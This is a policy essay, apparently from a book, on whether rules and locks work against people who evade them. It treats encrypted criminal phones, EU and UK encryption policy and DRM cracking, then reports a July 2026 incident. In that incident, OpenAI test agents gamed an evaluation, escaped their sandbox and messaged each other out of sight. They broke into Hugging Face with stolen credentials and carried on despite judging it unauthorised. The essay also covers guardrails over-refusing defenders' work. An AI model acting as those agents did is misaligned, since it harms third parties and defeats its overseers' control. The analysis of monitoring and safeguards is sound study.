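Thousands of big traffickers in Europe paid for special phones whose messages police were reading. If Zimmermann and Schneier were right about criminals, those messages should have been the hardest in Europe to read.

| Service | Users | When police read the messages | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EncroChat | About 60,000 | April to June 2020 | 6,558 worldwide by June 2023 |
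| Sky ECC | About 170,000, of whom police monitored some 70,000 | Live from mid-February to March 2021 | 48 in Belgium on the first day of raids, 9 March 2021, and many more later |
| ANOM | About 12,000 devices | October 2019 to June 2021 | More than 800 by 8 June 2021 |

EncroChat sold altered Android phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for every six months of service. French police got malware onto the handsets and collected messages there, where encryption no longer protected them. Belgian, Dutch and French investigators broke into Sky ECC the next year. The FBI went further and ran a service itself, called ANOM. An informant who was developing a new secure phone offered it to the bureau, which had a master key built into the system and attached to every message. Customers trusted ANOM because other criminals had sold it to them, and did not know that it was in effect a Clipper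 chip.

These buyers learned little about cryptography from police closures. When investigators broke up Sky ECC, many of its customers looked for another special phone, and the FBI reported that ANOM's active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000 within months. Signal was free throughout and offered better protection than EncroChat, which cost a customer about €4,000 in the first year.

These buyers had gone to trouble and expense to avoid ordinary phones, but they lacked the skill to judge what they were buying. Other offenders make no such effort. In 2023 technology companies sent more than 36 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the American clearing house for such reports, and most came from services on which the provider could see the content. Many reports are duplicates or concern people who shared an image in outrage, but plenty of offenders evidently use whatever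 app is already on their phone. In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew of an access scheme (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*), and the record since then mostly supports them.

Police read all three services without weakening anyone else's phone, so these cases do not show that they need exceptional access. Some EncroChat and Sky ECC customers may have had lawful reasons for privacy, however, and defence lawyers have contested the evidence in several countries. The arrest figures in the table also leave out criminals who protected their messages better, such as a trafficker who used Signal and kept his phone locked, and these criminals may do the most harm. The same method will not work for ever. After closing another service,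 Ghost, in September 2024, Europol said that criminals had spread across a wider range of tools.

### Apple's backups in Britain

The British government's dispute with Apple is about Advanced Data Protection, a setting that ordinary people use. Customers who turn it on keep the keys to their online backups on their own devices. Otherwise, Apple holds the keys and can unlock the backups in response to a warrant. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows ministers to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to stay able to give access when the law authorises it.

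Apple received such a notice and withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025. The government later dropped the order after American objections and issued a narrower one. Singh reports in *Apple vs UK Government* that the new order covers only users in Britain. Apple challenged it in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had served a notice, which ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and Martin reports that a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

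The government compares its powers to a judge's authority to let police search a home or a parcel, and says that the notice only preserves help Apple has long given. Apple replies that any access it built would weaken security for all its users. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* lists photos, notes and device backups among the data that British customers can no longer encrypt end to end, while Apple's messages, video calls and stored passwords keep that protection by default. A backup can still expose stored messages, because under the standard setting it may contain the key to them.

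A careful criminal can turn off online backups or encrypt files before uploading them, so the notice will mainly help police catch people who keep the default settings. But most of those people had never turned on the optional setting, and police could already get their backups with a warrant. The notice's added benefit comes from users who cared enough to turn the setting on but would not bother to replace it. That may be a small group, and anyone in Britain who wanted the setting for honest reasons has lost it.

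### Scanning messages in Europe

The European Commission's 2022 proposal against child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, would have allowed authorities to order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan what users send. An encrypted service would have to scan each message on the user's phone before encrypting it, a method known as client-side scanning. The usual tool turns each image into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Detecting new abuse images or the grooming of children requires software that guesses whether an image or conversation is abusive.

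Mondaq's *Chat Control* recounts that the European Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted services from compulsory scanning orders in 2023, and that in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning. Companies may still scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the temporary rules allowing this lapsed on 3 April 2026, and that the EU restored them in July until April 2028, amended to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages.

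Negotiators on the permanent law had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). On 1 December, a leak suggested that Ireland, now chairing, wanted to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports that the German bar association warned this could bring back client-side scanning. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but agreement was far from certain.

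In a letter summarised in TechRadar's *Chat Control*, more than 600 scientists from 34 countries called for limiting detection to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. They say that offenders can easily alter an image to escape fingerprint matching, and that nobody can build a reliable detector for new material or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. At a 1% error rate, a system that checked 10 million innocent chats would wrongly flag 100,000. In the formula, these false flags raise c for a very large N.

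Child-protection groups think that scanning only suspects would miss most of the abuse. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told TechRadar that limiting scanning in this way would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. When the temporary rules were about to lapse, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, stressed how much criminal investigations depend on the material companies find, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. That is good evidence that many offenders stay on services where companies can scan for abuse material. It is less clear how many would stay on an encrypted app they knew was scanning their phone, although the buyers of EncroChat are a reason not to assume that all would leave.

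### How encryption answers the four questions

Criminals can evade any access rule with a free program, but they have to know which program to trust, use it without mistakes and persuade their associates to do the same. An access rule could therefore expose many offenders. It would have less effect on q, the share of harm prevented, if the most capable offenders do the most damage, and it would hardly hinder a foreign intelligence service.

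Leakage hardly matters, because strong encryption has been public since PGP. Controls can now change only the defaults in ordinary products, and criminals who install something else no longer depend on those defaults.

People who obey the law do little harm by encrypting their messages, so A is small. Encryption has no equivalent of the suicides that a gun licence might prevent.

The effect on defenders is the deciding factor. Banks, hospitals, police officers and people hiding from violent partners rely on the same encryption methods as traffickers, often in the same apps, and exempting some of them would not fix a weakness built into everyone's software. Critics of exceptional access have overstated how readily criminals would escape it, but they are probably right to oppose it because D, the harm to defenders, could be so large. With a warrant, police can instead hack a suspect's phone,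 or a service built for criminals, and leave other people's encryption alone. This takes more work for each suspect and will miss some offenders whom a general access rule would catch.

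## Copy protection on music, films and games

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that controls what people can do with a song, film, book or game after they buy it. Encryption keeps a message secret when the sender and the recipient both want to shut other people out. A company that sells a film has a harder problem, because it wants to stop its customers from copying the film but must let them watch it.

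The seller encrypts the work and sends it with a licence that lists the permitted uses, such as playing it on three devices. Software or a chip in the customer's device reads the licence, finds the key, decrypts the work and plays it, without letting the customer see the key or save a decrypted copy. But the customer controls the device, which holds both the encrypted work and the means to decrypt it, so someone with enough skill can study the player as it runs and extract the key.

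The copy protection on DVDs failed in 1999, when programmers published DeCSS, a tool that removed it. Publishing the tool was arguably a crime in the United States, but people soon copied the code onto websites and T-shirts.

### One break supplies everyone

Three years later, four Microsoft engineers argued that this would keep happening. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied works, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

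1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

The first assumption is likely to hold for any mass-market product. Suppose a million people buy a film and each has a one in 100,000 chance of extracting an unlocked copy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. Under the other two assumptions, that copy then reaches everyone who wants it, including people who could never have broken the lock. The computer scientist Edward Felten called this "break once, infringe anywhere" on his blog Freedom to Tinker (2002).

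Someone who wants a pirated film can rely on a stranger's skill at breaking the copy protection, whereas EncroChat's customers had to judge their phones for themselves.

DeCSS worked on every DVD because all the discs used the same scheme. A designer can instead build devices that each have to be broken separately, so that a tool made for one doesn't work on the next. This helps less than one might expect, because a film unlocked on one device can be copied and played anywhere.

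The conclusion depends on how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues accepted that if people shared only within isolated groups of friends, even weak copy protection would be highly effective, since every group would need its own leaked copy. If any copy reaches everyone instantly, even sophisticated protection achieves nothing. In 2002, songs already spread almost that fast, but films were still slow to download.

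Lawsuits could also slow the spread of copies. The record companies crippled Napster, the first big file-sharing service, by suing over its central index. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so lawyers could target them. The four engineers expected such lawsuits to hurt file sharing without ending it.

They also thought that stronger locks could reduce sales. A song that plays on only three devices is worth less to a buyer than a pirated copy that plays on any device, so a seller who adds restrictions makes the free version more attractive.

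### What lawful buyers put up with

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold about two million music CDs containing a copy-protection program called XCP. When a customer played one of these discs on a Windows computer, XCP installed itself and hid every file whose name began with a particular string of characters. People who downloaded the same songs illegally did not get XCP or the problems it caused. The programmer Mark Russinovich found the program on his own machine and reported it on 31 October. Within two weeks, other people were distributing malicious software with file names that began with the same string, so that XCP would hide it. Sony BMG's first removal tool created another security hole, and the company recalled the discs in November.

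Other buyers lost access to things they had paid for. When Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019, the books its customers had bought stopped opening. Microsoft refunded the purchases and paid $25 to customers who lost notes they had written in their books. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) reports that legitimate buyers of the game Batman: Arkham Knight could not play it when they could not reach the server that checked their copies.

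The law adds a burden for people who test security. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking locks that control access to copyrighted works, and distributing tools to do so. In 2001 Felten's team withdrew a paper on flaws in music watermarks after the recording industry warned that publishing it could bring a lawsuit under the act. They presented it months later, after going to court themselves. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, had found problems with Sony BMG's software before Russinovich published, but he spent several weeks consulting lawyers while customers kept installing the software.

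Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on breaking locks. Exemptions expire unless renewed, and they do not legalise distributing lock-breaking tools. The Librarian did not grant a broad exemption for good-faith security research until 2015, fourteen years after the threat to Felten. In 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI models, mainly because the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201.

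### When a record label removed its locks

In April 2007 EMI became the first of the four major record companies to drop DRM from its whole catalogue of downloads. The other three finished doing so in April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this difference in timing to measure DRM's effect on sales, with monthly figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists.

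The study compares the change in EMI's sales with the change at the other labels over the same months, so anything affecting the whole industry cancels out. The gap between EMI's albums and the rest averaged about 22% before EMI dropped DRM and 32% afterward. After controlling for each album's age and popularity, Zhang estimated that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10%.

Obscure music gained most, with sales of albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years rising by 30%. For albums that had sold over a million, the estimate was slightly negative but very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter. The results therefore don't rule out that the locks protected sales of hits.

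Zhang thinks people discovered unfamiliar artists through songs their friends could now share. To test this, she looked at older albums that EMI's artists had made for rival labels, which still used copy protection. Sales of the less popular albums rose too. This is good evidence for her explanation, because the rival labels' albums had not become any easier to use or copy.

However, EMI's physical album sales rose by more than 19%, even though the change applied only to downloads. Discovery could also explain this, or something else at EMI may have raised all of its sales. The 10% estimate adjusts for each album's physical sales, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

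### What a cracked game loses

Denuvo, an anti-piracy system owned by Irdeto, has protected many of the biggest PC games since 2014. It builds checks into the game's code. Crackers traditionally had to find and disable these checks separately for each game, which could take months.

The economist William Volckmann, in *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2024), studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. The timing of cracks seemed random, as expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner than others, according to heise online's *Games*. He could therefore compare games cracked early with games cracked late, with little worry that the two groups would have sold differently anyway.

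Publishers rarely release sales figures. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, Volckmann estimated relative sales from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. Revenue fell by about 19% in each week that a crack was available. App2Top gives the effect on a game's total revenue, from which the last column follows by arithmetic:

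| When the crack appears | Total revenue lost | Share of the possible loss avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release week | 20% | None |
| Six weeks after release | 5% | 75% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost none | Almost all |

A game that would otherwise earn $50 million loses $10 million if the crack appears at once and $2.5 million if it appears after six weeks. Delaying the crack by six weeks is therefore worth $7.5 million to the publisher, even if everybody knows that the protection will eventually fail. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* reports that about three-quarters of the games in the study were still uncracked after seven weeks, although half had been cracked by five months.

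Copy protection on popular works fails, as *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* argued, but it can still pay for itself if a work earns most of its revenue before the protection is broken. After that, it mainly annoys customers. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, and TechSpot notes that several large publishers already remove it after the launch period.

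His figures rely on reviews and player counts, which would mislead if a crack changed how often paying customers wrote reviews or played. Every game in the study had Denuvo, so the comparison can't measure the sales lost when Denuvo puts customers off. A publisher would have to subtract those lost sales and Denuvo's fee from the extra revenue. The benefit to society as a whole is smaller still, because much of that revenue is money that players would otherwise have kept.

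Zhang's result is compatible with Volckmann's because EMI's locks could hardly delay piracy. Record companies sold most of the same songs on CDs that anyone could copy, so an album could be on file-sharing networks from the day it came out. A new PC game protected by Denuvo usually has no unlocked edition. In the formula, q was probably close to zero for most of EMI's catalogue and high for a new game, but both locks burdened buyers.

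### The delay disappears in 2026

Early in 2026, crackers found a faster method. The new bypasses use a hypervisor, software that runs beneath a computer's operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false answers, so the game runs as if the player had bought it. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that a pirated version of Resident Evil Requiem appeared within hours of its official release. By the end of April, people could reportedly crack or bypass every single-player Denuvo game except those for virtual reality, according to HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games*.

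On Volckmann's figures, a crack on release day would cost a publisher about 20% of revenue. A hypervisor bypass may cost the publisher less, because each pirate has to take a serious risk. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explains that players must switch off almost all of Windows' low-level security and give a stranger's hypervisor complete access to their computer. Some will probably buy the game instead.

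Irdeto promised updates to counter the bypasses. HotHardware also relays an unconfirmed report that some games could start requiring an online check every 14 days. This would be a small example of the asymmetry argument, since paying customers would have to connect while anyone with a working bypass could ignore the requirement.

Lawsuits avoid that problem by targeting the suppliers. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, says a cracker known as voices38 is reportedly the only person still fully removing Denuvo from new games. In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Ten days after that report, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group known for the hypervisor-based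 bypasses had shut down, and that a member had cited legal action as a concern. Deterring a handful of experts can matter a great deal when millions of people depend on them. But deterrence comes too late for games already cracked, and someone else may take over.

### When delay has value

Delaying cracks was valuable for games because their launch dates were fixed. Most players who wanted a game early bought it in the first few weeks, and a later crack could not undo those sales. When the timing of harm is fixed, a lock that works perfectly until time T prevents all the harm due before T. Live sport is an even clearer case, since a broadcast loses most of its value when the match ends.

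The same delay is worth much less if the harm is spread out. Suppose piracy would cost a record label the same amount every week for 20 years. A lock that lasts 12 weeks prevents 12/1,040 of the loss, or about 1.2%.

Often the harm begins whenever the adversary gets in, so a delay only postpones the loss unless someone uses the time to prevent it. A burglar who needs three months to open a safe still gets everything inside unless the owner moves the jewels first. Similarly, a delay before attackers learn to exploit a software flaw prevents harm only if someone repairs the flaw in that time. The few years that AI licensing might gain would also prevent harm only if someone used them to do so.

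Delay has no value if an unlocked copy is already available, as it was for most of EMI's songs. It has little value if the adversary loses nothing by waiting and the defenders do not prepare. It can do harm if the defenders trust the lock and put off other precautions.

### The four questions for copy protection

Being the first to break a title's copy protection takes rare skill and perhaps months of work. After that, evasion usually takes only a download, although the hypervisor bypasses still expose each user to a security risk. How long the first break takes therefore matters much more than the average difficulty of evasion.

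Nearly all illicit copies come from lawful ones, as crime guns do, but the number of leaks hardly matters. If a film company cuts leaked copies from 1,000 to 500, pirates notice no difference.

Copy protection can stop customers who would never crack it but might otherwise copy songs for their friends. Any harm this prevents belongs under A. But Zhang's results suggest that such sharing helped lesser-known artists, so preventing it may have hurt them on balance.

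Section 1201 and the methods some companies used to enforce their locks cause most of the harm to defenders. Sony BMG's customers would have been safer if researchers had been free to publish immediately. Exemptions can reduce this harm if they take effect before researchers need them and cover the tools as well as the research.

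## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Defending computers requires handling the same malicious code that is used to attack them, so a guardrail against hacking can also block defensive work. Hugging Face, a New York company whose website distributes AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 after AI agents broke into its servers. When its staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the evidence, guardrails blocked the requests. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

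### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' hacking ability, so it reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal package server, which fetched it for them.

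According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate.

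On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed online. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

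OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

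Hugging Face inferred from its records that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, according to a technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

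Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. They found that the agents had collected Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the break-in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source.

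### What Hugging Face called "the asymmetry problem"

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Its responders had to determine which credentials the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys. Reading the log by hand would have taken days, so they turned to an AI model, which meant sending it large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading hosted models for the analysis. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours, and running the model there kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company.

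The attacker obeyed no usage policy, while guardrails had delayed Hugging Face's own investigation. The company called this "the asymmetry problem". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an incident. But it added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Others drew a stronger conclusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions, CNA reported. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote, as quoted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The article appeared on 20 July, a day before the public learned where the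 agents had come from.

### How much the guardrails cost defenders

Sacks argues both futility and perversity. He says that guardrails don't restrain attackers, which would mean q is close to zero, and that they deprive the people under attack of a defense, which would mean D is large.

There is good evidence that other defenders run into the same problem as Hugging Face. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, but models still refused some requests that contained security-sensitive terms. They refused most often on some of the most urgent tasks, such as analysing malware and fixing weaknesses in a system.

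Guardrails can also block work that has little to do with hacking. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding assistant about new configuration options in git, a common tool for tracking code changes. The assistant returned a notice that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

Political pressure could make such refusals more common. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic distributing two models, after reports that someone had found a way around one model's cyber guardrails. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that experts feared companies would respond by removing abilities that defenders already relied on.

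The guardrails probably did Hugging Face little harm. They did not delay detection, because the company's AI-assisted monitoring had already raised the alarm. Its engineers had the skills and hardware to run a large model, and they could download GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model that Zhipu had released only a month earlier. A hospital with two IT staff would have been much worse off. Hugging Face would also have been much worse off if the attack had come before GLM-5.2 was released and no other open-weight model had been good enough.

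Sacks's claim that guardrails hampered only the defence is harder to sustain. OpenAI ran the test without the guardrails it uses on its public products, so the agents had not evaded them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its filters for customers would have flagged the agents' work on the test as unsafe. If so, controls like those that obstructed Hugging Face could have prevented the attack.

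These are OpenAI's own findings, some of them preliminary, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The findings also apply only to attackers who use a hosted model. A criminal can run an open-weight model with its guardrails removed, and Forlini notes that the security company Sysdig had already reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier in July. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that the gap between restricted defenders and unrestricted attackers would widen as open models improve. His warning may well prove right about future attackers, but it does not describe the one that broke into Hugging Face.

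### A law-abiding source

The agents came from OpenAI, a company with a known address, paying customers and a reputation to protect. If the law had required OpenAI to contain and monitor its agents during tests, it would probably have tried to comply, and any harm its efforts prevented would count under A.

A rule addressed to the agents would have been much less reliable. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others refused, but hundreds took part. OpenAI could stop all of them. It halted the active ExploitGym runs when it discovered the activity, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. An ownerless agent would have had no company to stop it.

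Whether a legal duty would have led OpenAI to act in time is less certain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The technical report gives the dates:

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The security leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
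| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed the package server, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

A rule requiring developers to stop a test whenever an agent broke out of its assigned environment would have applied by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff would still have had to recognise the breakout and obey the rule.

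OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have helped. It already used automated monitors to read agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, though OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. As the June episode showed, an alert also does not help if the person who receives it lets the test continue.

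OpenAI has since begun requiring monitors on every test or reinforcement-learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could require the same of every developer of models this capable. The burden on each would be heavy, since OpenAI reports significant expense and delays to its research, but few companies train such models, so N is small.

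METR wants developers to accept independent investigations into why their agents misbehave, including whether training rewarded the behaviour, and into whether the planned fixes would work. The investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Several other incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 also began with organisations that were trying to follow the rules:

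- *Anthropic's three breaches.* During cyber tests, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had given the models internet access by mistake.
- *A similar OpenAI case.* In another test by Irregular, an OpenAI model found credentials for a real website and used them to operate it.
- *The UK AI Security Institute's tests.* This government body deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access to see what they would do. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it.

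Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, of these cases, only the Hugging Face agents broke out of their environment. In the others, someone had given the models internet access. Every case took at least several days to detect, and some took months. Transformer also found that little in the law would have required developers to do better. The White House's framework was voluntary and reportedly did not call for safety tests before a company used a model internally, and state laws had loopholes.

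These cases probably overstate how much of the danger comes from compliant developers, because laboratories and government institutes investigate their failures and sometimes publish the findings, while criminals keep quiet about successful attacks. Even so, the list includes two of the leading AI companies and a government institute whose job is to make AI safer, and a policy aimed only at outlaws would have missed all of these incidents.

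### Verified access for defenders

Removing guardrails for everyone who claims to be a defender would not work well. CNA notes that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches fooled models by pretending to do defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that AI companies should instead control who gets which capabilities.

Verified access programmes do this by keeping guardrails for the public and relaxing them for approved users. To be approved, a defender proves their identity and describes their work, and an organisation also shows that it is a real business. The provider usually keeps records of the account's use and can withdraw access if it sees abuse.

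OpenAI introduced such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members with the most access could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

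OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into the programme, but this came after the emergency. Earlier membership would have helped only if OpenAI's models were among the hosted models that had blocked Hugging Face's work, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not name those models.

Anthropic runs a comparable programme with three levels, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

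| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The riskiest tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

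Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under Defense Access. Two days is quick for an application, but OpenAI's agents spread from one machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a company has to apply before an intrusion. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block some permitted work after approval.

The results so far are encouraging but come largely from the companies selling access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all now fixed. Poland's cyber response team found six in the software of MikroTik routers and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed, though that figure covers several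 companies' models. All these examples concern finding flaws in advance, so they provide little evidence of how well verified access works for a team in the middle of a break-in.

OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for simulated attacks. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That could help organisations such as the hospital with two IT staff, if they know to apply.

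Many defenders still get less access than they need. Anthropic excludes users of its free plan, and individuals cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. A security firm needs further approval for each service it offers to clients. Anthropic also requires members, with some exceptions, to let it retain their data. OpenAI may limit access where it cannot see how customers use its models. A responder who wants to keep stolen credentials in-house, as Hugging Face did, may still prefer an open-weight model.

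Daybreak's defensive level has its own restrictions. Some security researchers complain that these put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Some attackers will also gain access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse. An attacker who cannot pass them might steal an approved account, much as OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their account keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

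Suppose, using invented figures, that uniform guardrails prevent $100 million of harm a year but cost defenders $50 million in slower responses. A verified-access programme that removes four-fifths of the defenders' loss saves $40 million, so it is worth having as long as the extra harm by impostors and the cost of the checks total less than that. The programme can therefore be worthwhile even if some attackers get in, provided it reaches most of the defenders who would otherwise lose out.

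### How the intrusion answers the four questions

OpenAI had switched off the guardrails, so the agents did not have to evade them. Escaping the sandbox was harder and required previously unreported flaws, but the agents could work for days without giving up, and they found them. An outside attacker can avoid a hosted model's guardrails by downloading another model, but must then find hardware to run it and may have to accept weaker abilities.

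The damage reached Hugging Face without anyone copying the research model out of OpenAI, which is an unusual form of leakage. The agents' tools and stolen secrets also remained after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Protecting a model's parameters from theft would not have prevented any of this. Developers also have to control what agents can reach while they run and thoroughly remove what they leave behind.

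Compliant actors caused all the harm in this case, so it gives little support to the view that rules on law-abiding developers are pointless. A is large for duties to contain and monitor agents, and those duties need not weaken defenders elsewhere.

Guardrails on public products weaken defenders, and how much depends on what alternatives they have. Verified access can reduce the loss for defenders who enrol in time. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model instead, so a ban on such models would have made its position worse.

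## Identity checks on cloud customers and AI agents

Verified-access programmes check a customer's identity before relaxing a model's guardrails. Governments could require a similar check before anyone rents the computers that models run on. An agent that uses an open-weight model has no model provider that could refuse it service, but it still needs compute, which it usually has to pay for. Banks and websites could also ask AI agents themselves for identification.

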